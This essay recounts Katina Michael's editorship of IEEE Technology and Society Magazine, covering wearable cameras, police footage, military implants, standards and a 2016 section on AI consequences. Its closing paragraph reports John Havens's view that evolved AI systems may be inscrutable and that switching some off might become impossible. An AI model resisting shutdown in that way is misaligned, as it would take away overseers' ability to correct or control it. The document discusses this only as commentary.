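# Katina Michael as editor of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2012 to 2017

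## The magazine, its society and how Michael ran it

Katina Michael, a scholar of technology and its social effects, edited *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* from 2012 to 2017, while she taught at the University of Wollongong in Australia. The magazine is a quarterly about how engineering affects people. During her editorship, it published a 2014 issue on wearable cameras and a 2016 special section on artificial intelligence. It also covered subjects as varied as smart meters and schizophrenia.

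The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a worldwide professional body that publishes journals and sets technical standards. Most of its member societies cover a branch of engineering, such as computing or robotics, but the Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT), which owns IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, covers technology's effects on society. *IEEE SSIT Charitable Donations* (2015), an appeal for funds published in the magazine, describes SSIT as IEEE's forum for discussing and influencing the good and bad effects of technology, including its history and the responsibilities of the profession.

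The magazine grew out of a newsletter. Andrews (2021), then president of SSIT, recalled in *If a Colleague Asks* that the newsletter's first issue, in 1972, sought better ways of "predicting and evaluating the impact of technology on society." The magazine dates from January 1982, and Michael, Abbas and Roussos (2023) count eleven editors-in-chief since then in *Celebrating the First Four Years of IEEE TTS*.

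IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), advertising for Michael's successor, listed its readers as SSIT members and affiliates, research libraries and "other interested parties." SSIT had only 1,660 members in August 2012, according to board papers in IEEE SSIT's *Attachments SSIT Board of Governors Meeting* (2012). That was slightly more than the year before but far fewer than the 2,858 of 1991. Student membership had fallen from a peak of 337 to 25. The same papers show that SSIT depended on the magazine for most of its income. In 2011 the magazine brought in about $166,000 of the society's $205,000 income and cost about $115,000 to produce, but SSIT as a whole still lost some $48,000.

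The magazine publishes peer-reviewed scholarly papers, which outside specialists judge before the editor accepts them. It also publishes commentary, book reviews, interviews, columns and editorials without peer review, and Michael put many of her own views in the editorials. The editor is responsible for everything published. According to the 2016 notice, the post is unpaid and runs for three years, renewable once, though SSIT does pay a professional managing editor, who was Terri Bookman under Michael.

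### Michael before 2012, and the start of her term

Michael had worked in both industry and academia before she became editor. According to the biography on Arizona State University's *Katina Michael*, she worked at OTIS Elevator and Andersen Consulting, then spent five years as a network engineer at the telecommunications firm Nortel before joining Wollongong in 2002. Her 2003 doctoral thesis was on automatic identification, which covers techniques ranging from bar codes to radio tags. Her later research dealt with tagging and microchipping people. Her farewell editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) cites a 2007 paper with Amelia Masters on radio tags for people and a 2009 comparison of American state laws on microchipping humans. In 2009 she also published a reference volume with her frequent co-author M.G. Michael, subtitled *from Bar Codes to Chip Implants*.

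The two Michaels also wrote a paper, "Uberveillance", for a conference of privacy commissioners in Montreal in 2007. They use the word to mean constant surveillance by devices on or inside the body. An example would be an implant that reports its bearer's location hour by hour and, unlike a phone, cannot be left at home.

In *sousveillance*, ordinary people do the recording, often of those in authority, with cameras they carry or wear. A bystander who films an arrest is practicing it. The Toronto engineer Steve Mann coined the term from the French *sous*, "under," and IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013) lists him as one of Michael's associate editors.

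She already had ties to SSIT. IEEE SSIT's *Minutes of the Board of Governor's Meeting* (2009) record her joining by Skype from Australia for the discussion of the society's 2010 symposium. The board was interviewing two candidates for editor in May 2011, according to IEEE SSIT's *Minutes of the Society on Social Implications of Technology (SIT-30)*.

Arizona State gives Michael's term as 2012 to 2017. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) still named her as editor in December of that year, and IEEE SSIT announced that Jeremy Pitt of Imperial College London would succeed her on January 1, 2018. The same announcement describes her as completing a second three-year term, so her first would have begun in January 2012. That start date fits the October minutes of IEEE SSIT (2011), which record that her predecessor, Keith Miller, would become publications chair on January 1.

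Judging from the editors' terms of office, the March 2012 issue, volume 31, number 1, was very probably Michael's first. A new editor's first issue usually contains papers that the previous editor accepted, so the date is weak evidence of whose taste the issue reflects.

### What she wanted in 2012

Michael set out her priorities in two editorials in late 2012. In the September editorial, *Social Implications of Technology*, Michael (2012) described how she, M.G. Michael and three other SSIT members of varying backgrounds had spent two intense months writing a paper on the field's past, present and future for the centennial issue of *Proceedings of the IEEE*. She wrote that she felt privileged to work with the other four. The editorial's subtitle is the Italian title of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, and its keywords range from "positive application" to "misuse" and "abuse."

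Michael's December piece in *IEEE T&S Magazine* (Michael, 2012) was more of a manifesto. She called the magazine's condition "transformative" and said it would go digital in 2013, a change she described as "Going Green." She also reported "tremendous growth in quality international submissions," readers with interests across disciplines, and attention from the media.

SSIT's board voted for online publication in March 2011, before it chose Michael as editor, but then put the change off because IEEE planned to convert all its periodicals in 2013. Miller (2012) told readers about the move in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine is Going Green*, a board message in the second issue of 2012. Money was a large part of the appeal. At its July meeting, the board of IEEE SSIT (2012) expected electronic publication to save about $25,000 the following year, which would halve the society's deficit.

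At the board's November meeting, Michael asked whether online publishing would allow more pages, shorter papers or discussion between readers. According to the minutes (IEEE SSIT, 2012), Bookman replied that very little would change, because the software only turned a PDF into pages that flip, and that each additional page would cost $75. In a draft request for bids dated the next day, Michael sought a new SSIT website that could handle the submission, peer review and tracking of papers and perhaps, later, several languages. She wanted it live by April 2, 2013. At the end of 2015 she still wanted a better web portal for the magazine, although by then authors could submit through ScholarOne, IEEE's standard online system.

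At least one colleague agreed with Michael that the magazine was growing. Laura Jacob (2013) wrote in *Firsts and Goals*, her first message as SSIT's president, that both the magazine and the membership had expanded over the past year. As president, Jacob had an interest in good news, and neither woman's statement includes a count of submissions.

### The review of 2015

The IEEE's Periodicals Review and Advisory Committee examines each of the institute's periodicals every five years. In March 2015 it asked SSIT for detailed data. Michael described what followed in her December editorial, *Reflecting on the Contribution of T&S Magazine to the IEEE* (2015): a report of about 50 pages, a meeting with the committee in New Jersey, then written feedback and a reply. She did not disclose what the feedback was. The editorial, which the society reposted online under the same title (IEEE Technology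 and Society Magazine, 2017), is an editor's account of her own magazine, written partly to thank its contributors, so its judgments need more care than its counts, which are useful.

The period under study, March 2010 to July 2015, is awkward for judging Michael because Miller was editor for nearly two years of it. Over the whole period the magazine published 272 articles, of which 131 were peer-reviewed and 35 were book reviews. The rest included 16 editorials, 14 "Leading Edge" technology columns, interviews, letters and fiction.

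Michael's first piece of evidence is a concept map of the article titles, made with Leximancer, a program that finds which words tend to occur together and draws the clusters. She was encouraged to see humanitarian engineering, ethics, education and sustainability on the map, with privacy, security and trust also prominent, and concluded that the magazine was fulfilling SSIT's mission. The map is weak evidence for that conclusion. It can show that authors used the society's vocabulary, which they would be likely to do when submitting to its magazine, but not how good the articles were. It also cannot show a change of direction, because it combines Miller's issues with Michael's.

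The tables of themes are better for that, because they go issue by issue. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) lists the technologies, and the following page of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) the social questions. A selection:

| Year | Editor | Technologies | Social questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Before Michael | Telehealth, uberveillance, implants, GPS tracking | Disability, profiling, nuclear waste |
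| 2011 | Before Michael | Cyberattacks, radio-tag security, social networks | Women, poverty, voyeurism, digital divide |
| 2012 | Michael | Drones, e-policing, autonomous vehicles, affective computing | Telephone interception, autonomy, elections |
| 2013 | Michael | Cloud computing, gaming, open source, crowdsourcing | Bias, clean energy, psychological wellbeing |
| 2014 | Michael | Smart grids, wearables, lifelogging, big data, artificial agents | Data ownership, children, the NSA |
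| 2015 | Michael | Brain-computer interfaces, deep brain stimulation, cybernetics | Informed consent, mental illness, accountability |

Michael's subjects, implants and tracking, were in the magazine before she became its editor in 2012. The June 2010 issue had uberveillance and implants among its themes, and "cyborg rights" appeared in September 2011. The later rows suggest that the body remained a theme, with cameras and cochlear implants in June 2014 and electrodes in the brain in June 2015. Artificial intelligence barely appears. Robotics, affective computing (machines that detect or imitate emotion) and "artificial agents" come up, but the phrase "artificial intelligence" isn't in either table for any issue. The special section on it came a year after the review.

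Michael credited her predecessor, Miller, with having "spearheaded" internationalization, the 2012 theme she had pushed hardest, and wrote that the work was still going strong. The share of authors from the United States was 37 percent, against 30 percent from Europe, Africa and the Middle East together, 26 percent from Asia and the Pacific, and 4 percent from Canada. She saw a "visible redistribution" in these numbers, but they are averages for the whole period with no earlier figures for comparison, so readers cannot tell whether the shares changed. Grouping Africa with Europe also hides one of the gaps she went on to mention. The editorial gives no number of submissions, acceptance rate or breakdown by country, so her 2012 claim about a surge of good work from abroad is plausible but untested.

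Readers downloaded about 48,000 papers from the magazine in 2014, which placed it around 150th of 338 IEEE publications. Its impact factor, roughly the average number of citations in a year to each article from the two years before, was 0.56, the highest in five years. Michael compared this with 0.520 for *Ethics and Information Technology* and 0.271 for *Technology in Society*, and wrote that the magazine was "widely considered the number 1 publication outlet" for its combination of subjects.

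The magazine's lead over *Ethics and Information Technology* is small. Michael reports 24 to 28 peer-reviewed papers a year. If the formula counts only those, 0.56 represents around thirty citations in all, and the lead is about two citations. She also encouraged contributors to cite the magazine more often in other outlets. Editors commonly do this, but it is a reason not to read much into a small rise.

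She was more convincing about the magazine's problems. Rapid expansion had brought "significant issues," including a backlog of accepted articles not yet published. She expected to clear it, apart from book reviews, by the end of the year. She promised that the new ScholarOne workflow would cut review times substantially from 2016, but warned that this depended on reviewers being available and prompt. The magazine also needed more reviewers, more authors from Canada and from Central and South America, more SSIT members in South America and Africa, and attention to gender balance.

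The changes most clearly attributable to her years are in how the magazine worked. It got a new design and new types of entry, so that opinion, interviews and columns could appear alongside research. The special sections she listed, on national security, privacy, smart grids, collective action and sustainability, all fall within her term. She also acknowledged that an article might "jump the queue" if it suited the theme of an issue or something in the news. This made single issues more coherent and topical, but because the magazine was a quarterly with a backlog, some authors whose papers were already waiting presumably had to wait longer.

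### Awards

IEEE SSIT reported that the magazine had won a 2015–2016 Distinguished award from the Society for Technical Communication, the highest level at the chapter stage, and that the win automatically entered it in the international competition.

The FOLIO awards, trade prizes for magazines' editorial work (the "Eddies") and design (the "Ozzies"), are harder to confirm. IEEE Computer Society counted 2,800 entries and more than 250 awards in 33 categories for 2016. Michael, Abbas and Roussos write of the magazine's "success" in them and treat it as one reason SSIT felt ready to start a second, more academic journal. They give no year or category, and their two references are to the Technical Communication award and the FOLIO home page. The magazine may well have won, but the years and categories remain unconfirmed. Michael's own award is better documented, since IEEE SSIT's *Brian M.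 O'Connell Award* lists her as the 2017 recipient of the society's prize for distinguished service.

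## Wearable cameras, implants and forensic standards

### The Summer 2014 issue

The Summer 2014 issue, "Beyond Human," was largely about cameras that people carry or wear. Google had announced Glass, spectacles with a camera and a small display, in April 2012. The contents list in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2014) includes an article on Glass and traffic safety and an interview with Cecilia Abadie, one of its early users. Several other pieces are about the police, who had begun to wear cameras and were also appearing in other people's videos. The magazine reposted many of these articles online in June 2017, so some carry that date.

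Michael's editorial, which she first published in *The Conversation* in October 2012, opens the issue. In *Beyond Human* (2017) she begins by wishing she could record an idea while driving or cooking, without a keyboard. She then turns to Steve Mann, who in the early 1990s set out to record nearly everything he saw. She writes that the wearer of such equipment walks around "exactly like a mobile CCTV," and that the recordings are open to analysis "by police, the government, your boss, and potentially anyone." She wonders when and why lifeloggers, people who record their whole lives, choose to switch off the camera.

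"Drones Humanus," a short essay that runs just before the issue's longer articles, takes the worry further. Christine Perakslis of Johnson & Wales University wrote it with Michael and Jeremy Pitt, who later succeeded Michael as editor, and IEEE SSIT has posted the text. It begins with Perakslis's elderly neighbor, who wanted binoculars to watch a house she thought suspicious. The essay suggests that she could soon buy a birdlike drone that perches in a neighbor's tree and records for hours. A wearable camera can do more than that drone because its wearer is already inside other people's homes, offices and trains. The elderly neighbor might use one to record her life for her descendants and supplement her pension with what it records of other people.

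The rest of the essay is about memory. People show different sides of themselves to family, to colleagues and on the internet, and siblings tell different stories about the same childhood. Perakslis, Pitt and Michael feared that if a recording could correct every story, "machine-perfected recollections" would replace the stories and leave each person with one fixed character. They also pointed out that as long as only some people record, the lifeloggers decide what goes into the history and can omit or distort things.

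The first fear assumes a record that nobody can escape, and the second a record that its owner can doctor. The two are compatible if they affect different people, since the wearer can edit the footage and the people in it cannot. That is a good argument about power. The claim about losing the ability to tell stories is much weaker. The authors offer no evidence for it, and families have long argued over photographs and letters without giving up storytelling. The comparison with drones is also imperfect, because a drone has an operator and a wearer usually decides for herself where to look. The comparison works best where someone else pays for the footage or can demand it.

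### Police, law and the public

Richard Kay, who trains public-safety officers, wrote about body cameras from the officer's side in *Technology and Operational Safety* (2017). He argued that a camera records everything in its frame, while an officer under threat notices only a few things, so an honest officer's memory may differ from the video. He also listed physical risks: a camera can shatter, its cable can tangle or choke the officer, and a suspect may attack the officer to destroy the evidence. He wanted investigators to hear a warning about these limits before they watched any footage. Kay gives no figures on how often any of this happens, so his article lists things to check for but doesn't measure the danger. His point about attention may be right, but it also favors the police when a video looks bad for them.

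In *The Police Crisis of Visibility* (2017), Kevin Haggerty and Ajay Sandhu looked at the cameras that officers do not control. Police had long relied on having few witnesses, they wrote, and on winning when it was one person's word against another's, but cellphones changed that. Video of an officer pushing Ian Tomlinson to the ground at the 2009 London protests, and of officers repeatedly firing tasers at Robert Dziekanski in Vancouver airport in 2007, led to formal inquiries into both deaths. Some officers responded by covering their badge numbers or seizing phones. Haggerty and Sandhu expected such censorship to fail and disputes to shift to how to interpret the footage. Haggerty recalled a baton class in which the instructor taught students to keep shouting "stop resisting arrest," partly for the benefit of anyone watching.

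The articles on law reached opposite results in two countries. Roger Clarke, a Canberra consultant, reviewed the Australian rules in *The Regulation of Point of View Surveillance* (2012), a draft of his article for the issue, and found that law enforcement agencies had considerable scope to use point-of-view cameras. He listed attempts at reform, including recommendations in New South Wales in 2005, a brief discussion by the national law reform commission in 2008, and a proposed law for public places in Victoria in 2010. Clarke (2014) concluded that legislatures "need to rise from their torpor." He had cited the commission's 2008 proposal to let people sue over serious invasions of privacy, such as unauthorized surveillance. Australia's Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 eventually created such a right from June 2025.

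German law was stricter. In *Observing Crowd-Sourced Surveillance through the Eyes of the German Basic Law* (2014), Saskia Hufnagel explained that in 2008 Germany's Constitutional Court had derived a right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems from the constitution. Hufnagel said the court was strictest about data the state gathers. Such a right restrains the police more directly than it does a neighbor wearing a camera.

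The only substantial fieldwork on the public came from Canada, where Brenda McPhail, Andrew Clement, Joseph Ferenbok and Arndis Johnson conducted 156 interviews on the streets of one large city, at places where cameras or warning signs were fairly obvious. They asked participants aged 19 to 65 whether they had noticed the cameras, what they thought happened to the images and whether they would ever want to see footage of themselves. The team adapted these questions from the federal privacy commissioner's 2008 guidelines.

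*I'll Be Watching You* (2017) reports that most participants knew cameras often recorded them, but few had noticed the signs near where they stood. More than half felt safer with cameras around. Some believed that someone was watching live and would send help, although at many sites nobody watches. Relatively few knew that privacy rules applied, and even fewer knew what the rules were, but almost everyone thought there should be some. Participants accepted the use of footage to identify a thief but were often uneasy about stores using it to profile customers.

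McPhail and colleagues warned that their sample did not represent Canada. The setting is also a problem, because people asked about cameras while standing beside one are likely to seem more aware of them than usual. If anything, this makes their ignorance of the rules more striking.

The team also built SurveillanceWatch, an app for photographing cameras and signs and mapping them. A red pin meant no sign, yellow an inadequate one, striped green and yellow one that met the legal minimum, and green a sign clearly better than that. Users had documented 240 installations. On 150 meters of Bloor Street West in Toronto, the map showed seven cameras in six installations, three of them without a sign. No private installation reported up to then met the legal minimum. Volunteers chose what to photograph, so the figures cannot be used to estimate a national compliance rate, but they do show that violations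 were common enough for amateurs to find easily.

### Does filming back balance surveillance?

Mann, who contributed a short opinion piece to the issue, thinks that sousveillance, or watching from below, is the cure for hidden watching from above. His 2016 paper, *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)*, gives the argument in engineering terms. In a feedback loop between a person and a machine, the machine must be able to sense the person, and the person must be able to sense what the machine is doing. To show how it feels when the person can't, he built a light switch that responds only after three to five seconds and ignores about one press in ten. People press it, see nothing happen, press again and turn the light back off. He regards surveillance without sousveillance, such as cameras hidden inside streetlights, as a "half-truth"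 of the same kind.

Mann's view explains the Tomlinson and Dziekanski cases well, because bystanders' recordings made it possible to challenge the officials' account of events. But the step from machines to institutions is a problem. Someone who can see what a light switch is doing can correct it, while someone who films an officer still needs a prosecutor, a judge or a newspaper to act. In the 1992 trial over the beating of Rodney King, the defense had a police trainer go through a bystander's video frame by frame and justify each blow, and the jury acquitted. Haggerty and Sandhu used this as their main example of the fight over what recordings mean. A federal jury convicted two of the officers the following year, so the recording was worth having, but it did not settle the matter alone. Clarke made a related objection, that powerful people have "considerable capacity to avoid being monitored."

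Mann's mathematics also leaves out the political question of who keeps the footage and what they can do with it. He defines a function ψ around a camera or microphone such that the integral of ψψ* over time, where ψ* is the complex conjugate of ψ, indicates how likely the device is to detect someone. The value rises as a person comes closer or moves in front of the lens. This is a sensible way to map what a sensor can pick up, but the result would be the same for a police camera and a protester's camera of identical make.

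The reference list of "Drones Humanus," in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2014), includes Katina and M.G. Michael's 2013 article "No Limits to Watching?" and their chapter with Perakslis, whose title warns that there are limits to "veillance," meaning watching of every kind. In the abstract of *Redefining Surveillance*, from the end of 2014, Katina Michael noted that ordinary people could buy recording devices over the counter that had once required special clearance. If many people use them, a passerby passes cameras on faces and jackets as well as on walls, and the police may obtain both sets of recordings. Two people filming each other may be in balance, but that doesn't protect a third person in the background.

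SurveillanceWatch, a tool for monitoring those who carry out surveillance, is a small real example. Some users submitted the home cameras of private citizens, so the researchers had to look for ways to keep these off the map. But the Michaels' worry also has a weakness when it covers cameras in general, because it doesn't distinguish a recording of a fatal arrest from one of a dinner party. A society that discouraged both would have less evidence against its police.

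An article on the ethics of filming in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2014) offers a way to separate them. Filming a serious crime, including one by an officer, has the strongest justification, because the images can serve as evidence. Filming police who are doing their jobs has a weaker one, based on their accountability to the public. Between private individuals, no obvious civic duty justifies filming, and the harm depends on how the images are used. A stranger loses little privacy if a picture stays in a private album, but a picture on a blog can be copied and analyzed in ways that neither the photographer nor the stranger can control. This seems right, and it supports Mann on the police and the Michaels on the lifelogger. The distinction is harder to apply to a camera that runs all day, since the wearer cannot know in advance which kind of scene is coming. In the same issue, Jay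 Stanley wrote that police departments' cameras might check police power or become "just another form of government surveillance."

Some of the 2014 concerns have since come true. In *Police Visibility*, Newell (2021) studied officers who routinely wore body cameras and were increasingly filmed by bystanders; his subtitle refers to the cameras' "false promise." Google stopped selling the first consumer version of Glass in January 2015, but since 2021 Meta and the owner of Ray-Ban have sold camera glasses that look much like ordinary ones. McPhail and colleagues had warned that face recognition would link people's online faces to their physical ones. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, did this with Meta's glasses and a commercial face-search engine, which let them find the names and other personal details of strangers they passed. The fear about memory depends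 on universal lifelogging, which has not happened.

### Implants and soldiers

The magazine devoted its March 2017 issue to the military use of implants, which, unlike cameras worn on the face, the wearer cannot take off. The masthead in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) names Michael as editor, and the issue's web page credits no guest editor. One contribution is the closing remarks from a 2016 workshop in Melbourne on the social implications of national security. Clarke's article on Australian law began at an earlier workshop in the same series, held in Sydney in 2012, so the series supplied material for both issues.

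The introduction on the web page *Special Issue on Military Use of Implantable Technologies* (2017) covers exoskeletons, night-vision headsets and a possible "super-soldier." The issue's contents are broader than its title and include an ethical framework for human augmentation, a look back at human microchipping and an essay asking what happens if technology makes a disability irrelevant. The issue also contains an interview with an Orthodox bishop, Kallistos Ware, about religion and science, and an article on why 3D television failed.

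R.E. Burnett's commentary deals most directly with the control of weapons. Heather Roff and Peter Singer had written about the choice facing the next American president on autonomous weapons. They distinguished systems that wait for a person's input, with a human "in the loop," from systems that a person only monitors and systems in which nobody can intervene. Burnett (2017), in *Brain Implants and Memory*, objected that this distinction assumes a clear line between the human and the machine. A soldier with a brain implant might use it to process information and then decide whether to fire. But others could also treat the soldier as a platform, which Burnett called a "human information appliance," with the implant sending signals to people or systems elsewhere that make every decision about lethal force.

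The scenario was speculative in 2017, and Burnett based it on technical capability alone. It is useful for testing rules for autonomous weapons. A soldier whose body carries the signal but who decides nothing would technically satisfy a rule that requires a human in the loop. A better rule would have to specify what the human must know and be able to refuse.

Consent raises a similar difficulty. A patient can usually refuse an implant without penalty, but a soldier who refuses may lose a posting or a career, and comrades who accept may put pressure on the rest. Even a soldier who freely agreed to an implant for better memory would not have agreed to let others act through it. Removal is also a concern because the implant may remain after the soldier leaves the service. These questions follow from Burnett's example, though he is concerned with who decides to use force.

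### The case against a good standard

In the editorial *Can Good Standards Propel Unethical Technologies?*, published six months before the implants issue, Michael (2016) explained why she would not help write a technical standard for implants. She drew on her experience as a volunteer on the Standards Australia committee for forensic analysis, where she represented the Consumers Federation of Australia from 2010 to 2016. The committee covers the collection, storage and interpretation of evidence, from DNA to tire marks, and produced six standards in six years.

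Michael's master's project in law had been on *S. and Marper v. The United Kingdom*, in which two people asked the police to destroy their fingerprints and DNA after one was acquitted and the other's case was dropped. The police refused, and in 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that keeping the material violated their right to privacy. She joined wanting to keep Australia from following Britain, where by her figures the national database held DNA from about six million people, or one in eleven. Her description of British practice was partly out of date by 2016, since the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 had ended indefinite retention for most people without a conviction.

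Michael's account of the committee is friendly. Members explained technical points patiently and listened to consumers, though they met at a police advisory agency and some cared most about getting the forensics right so that criminals faced justice. Michael wrote that she learned a standard could push a product or process "further than was ever intended."

1. With money and the right people in the room, a country can produce a standard in about a year. If the international standards body then takes it up, it gains momentum.
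2. Industry pays people to do this work, while consumer representatives are volunteers with little time. The side that wants the product therefore has more influence over the text.
3. A committee that is writing a standard has already accepted that the product will exist. Its members can improve the product but can hardly conclude that nobody should make it.
4. Implants for payment or access, as opposed to therapy or prosthetics, are something that in Michael's view nobody should promote, because they lead toward uberveillance.
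5. So if she led the work on a standard for them, she would be helping them along, however good the standard was.

The editorial's argument depends on a third step that it leaves implicit. The editorial was prompted by a conversation with Regina Godfredson, who coordinated the federation's standards work and asked for ideas for future projects. The federation received funding for standards, and Michael first thought of non-medical implants. She had in mind VeriChip, an identification chip that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2004. Its maker intended it for the upper arm, but people in trials of payment and building access soon had it implanted in their wrists and hands. In 2007 Michael had cited an official report about the removal of one, and she asked how a company could design an implant with no procedure for taking it out. The chip needed the agency's approval only because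 of its health application.

She admitted she was torn between wanting, as a consumer advocate, to "get in there quick" and press for ethics, and wanting, as an academic, to let someone else do it and be ready to respond. She wrote that she was sure she "could create some very good standards" for some very unethical technologies. She decided against leading the project, but conceded that implants might spread anyway.

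The VeriChip case supports Michael's argument less than she suggests. The move from arm to hand does show a device being used beyond the purpose a regulator approved. But a standard can make a product cheaper and more respectable without creating demand for it. The chip sold poorly despite official approval, and its maker gave it up in 2010.

The best reply to Michael uses her own examples. A standard could have required VeriChip's maker to provide a removal procedure and limited the purposes for which the chip could identify its bearer. The editorial describes a publicist for the video game *Deus Ex: Mankind Divided* who wanted to open an implant shop as a promotion. The medical regulator said the implants were not medical devices, the police seemed not to care, and nobody could point to a law. Declining to write a standard in that situation leaves the matter to whoever opens the shop. Michael's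 years on the forensic committee also support this reply, because she took part to limit a technology she feared.

She has an answer to the last point, which is that police forces were already using DNA when she joined the committee, so a standard could restrain them without prompting them to start. Non-medical implants were still rare, and investors and buyers would have taken a standard as a sign that the product was established. The distinction is reasonable, but it gives her only a reason to wait, and she herself wrote that implantation was "taking place right now." Her stronger point is that legislatures, rather than standards committees, should decide whether a product is allowed to exist, and she referred the publicist to a draft Bodily Integrity Act by the privacy campaigner Katherine Albrecht. A legislature could ban implants that employers or shops impose and leave a committee to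 make the permitted ones removable.

IEEE also moved toward writing ethical standards. In the magazine's June 2017 issue, Koene (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias*, described a proposed standard on bias in algorithms, to accompany one on the transparency of autonomous systems. Koene argued that without a concerted effort algorithms would entrench existing prejudice. In the same issue, Michael (2017) and her co-authors called the IEEE initiative behind these projects "a step in the right direction." This was consistent with her view on implants, since biased algorithms were already in use and implants for shopping mostly were not. SSIT now has its own standards committee, with 18 working groups and more than 200 volunteers, according to slides by IEEE SSIT (2024). The committee's web page, the IEEE Standards Association's *Society on Social Implications of Technology Standards Committee*, lists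 engineering standards alongside regulation and legislation as ways to deal with harm, so it does not rule out the answer Michael wanted on implants.

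## Living with artificial intelligence: the issues of December 2016 and June 2017

The magazine ran its special section on artificial intelligence (AI) in December 2016, three months after Michael explained why she would not help write a standard for implants. The issue's theme was *Unintended Consequences of Technology*. The magazine asked strangers on Australia's Sapphire Coast what those consequences were, and Michael made the cover from their answers.

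Michael, M.G. Michael and Ramona Pringle, who taught media at Ryerson University in Toronto, had invited articles for *IEEE Potentials*, another of the institute's magazines. In their guest editorial, *The Paradox of Technological Potential*, they wrote that they had received so many strong articles that they added a section in Michael's magazine. The *Potentials* issue was largely about surveillance and predictive policing, and the added section was about AI.

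### Four kinds of consequence

The guest editorial depends on a distinction from sociology between unintended consequences, which the person acting did not aim at, and unanticipated consequences, which nobody foresaw. Robert K. Merton wrote in 1936 about the "unanticipated" consequences of action, and later writers often used "unintended" as if it meant the same thing. Pringle and the Michaels drew on more recent work to separate the two. If the makers of a phone game want players to keep coming back, and expect that a few will become addicted, the addiction is unintended but anticipated.

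The distinction matters for blame because a company can truthfully deny that it intended a harm it fully expected, but the denial is a poor excuse. The law often treats people who knowingly take an unjustified risk as reckless, even if they hoped nothing would happen. The editorial doesn't maintain the distinction. Its diagram, in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), divides unintended consequences into "unexpected benefits," "unexpected drawbacks" and "perverse results," which leaves no obvious place for an ordinary harm that somebody expected.

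The editorial then sorts consequences into four categories. Three come from Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, who in 2002 answered a question about Iraq and weapons of mass destruction by distinguishing known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek added unknown knowns, the beliefs and practices that people "pretend not to know about." Pringle and the Michaels applied all four to technology:

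| Category | Meaning | Example in the editorial |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Consequences that history has taught people to expect | New devices widen the gap between people who can afford them and people who can't |
| Known unknowns | Problems that common sense can predict, with uncertain effects | Talking dolls, voice assistants and home cameras that threaten privacy |
| Unknown unknowns | Consequences that no evidence points to | Robots that help elderly people dress and remember their tablets |
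| Unknown knowns | Consequences that makers could foresee but do not admit | Phone games that encourage addiction |

The robots are a poor example of unknown unknowns, because anyone who imagines a machine dressing an elderly person can list some of the risks in advance, such as injury, loss of privacy or fewer visits from relatives. Nobody can name an unknown unknown beforehand, though people may be able to say where surprises are likely.

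The editorial's longest example is the attack on Dyn on October 21, 2016, which was still going on during the writing. Dyn was a company that translated web addresses into the numbers computers use, and when attackers overwhelmed it, many well-known sites became hard to reach. The attackers used malicious software called Mirai, which searched the internet for cameras, home routers and similar devices and tried common factory passwords until one worked. The owners usually noticed nothing. The attackers could then direct all the infected devices to send traffic to one target, which is called a distributed denial-of-service attack. The editorial says that nearly half the American internet was down, an exaggeration written during the attack.

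Pringle and the Michaels put the attack and the weaknesses that made it possible in different categories. Attacks of this type were known knowns, because everyone could expect more of them. The weaknesses of the devices were unknown knowns, because developers racing to market "overlook key security and privacy considerations." But the editorial does not specify whose knowledge the categories describe. The security journalist Brian Krebs, whose blog it quotes, already knew that many of the devices were "essentially unfixable," so the flaw was a known known to him, but it was an unknown unknown to a family with an infected baby monitor.

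The editorial mentions a tool that would have helped, the Johari window, which Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham devised in 1955. As Andrews explained in 2021, it classifies information by whether it is known to us and whether it is known to others. A maker has a blind spot if outsiders can see a flaw it has missed, and is hiding something if it knows about a flaw that outsiders do not. "Unknown knowns" covers both, although a blind spot calls for outside testing and concealment for duties to disclose and penalties for lying. Andrews also lists willful ignorance among Merton's sources of unanticipated consequences, which fits a manufacturer that avoids testing because it suspects what it would find.

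The editorial offers evidence of carelessness in the making of the cameras and routers, but none of a cover-up. Some remedies work whether the maker was careless or dishonest. British law, for example, has banned easily guessed default passwords on consumer devices since April 2024. The attackers also misjudged the consequences. One participant who pleaded guilty had been trying to take Sony's PlayStation network offline, according to the US Department of Justice in 2020.

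Pringle and the Michaels nevertheless concluded that the unknown unknowns "may not be the biggest problem we are facing," and that deliberately covering up unknown knowns may be worse. They accused some technologists in AI and robotics, whom they did not name, of knowing "full well" what their work could do to society. They wrote that these technologists play down the effects, refuse to admit that anything could go wrong, or admit a risk and ask everyone to come along anyway. But admitting a risk and going ahead is not a cover-up. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that AI carried a risk of human extinction, and their companies continued to build AI. People can object to that, but not on the ground that the companies concealed the danger.

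Nobody can check whether concealment is a bigger problem than ignorance, because nobody can count unknown unknowns. The editorial predicts that more complex technology will produce more of them, with more severe results, which weakens its case for ranking concealment above ignorance. The better reason to concentrate on concealment is that people can do something about a harm that someone already foresees.

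The authors called their attitude "cautious optimism." It was more guarded than the "really positive view" of unintended consequences that the historian Edward Tenner had recommended. They wanted people to steer technology toward sustainable causes and believed people could then expect "at least some positive return," but they didn't explain who would do the steering.

### Values for machines that nobody can read

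John Havens, who directed IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, wanted engineers to do it from the start. His article "Updating a Declaration," which IEEE SSIT has posted, is an excerpt from his 2016 book *Heartificial Intelligence*. Havens had planned to write a manifesto for AI but decided that a list of ten rules for programmers was impossible. He proposed a new Universal Declaration of Human Rights for life with autonomous machines, though he saw that its words would be hard to program. "Liberty," for example, might mean a program's freedom to change itself or its operators' freedom to control it.

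Havens took a second difficulty, the "inscrutability paradox," from the writer James Barrat. People write all the code in a "designed" system and can inspect it, but an "evolved" system, such as a neural network, develops its behavior through training or selection, so its makers may be unable to explain what it does. Havens concluded that ethical standards would be useless for such systems unless developers built them in at the earliest stage, and that switching some systems off might become impossible.

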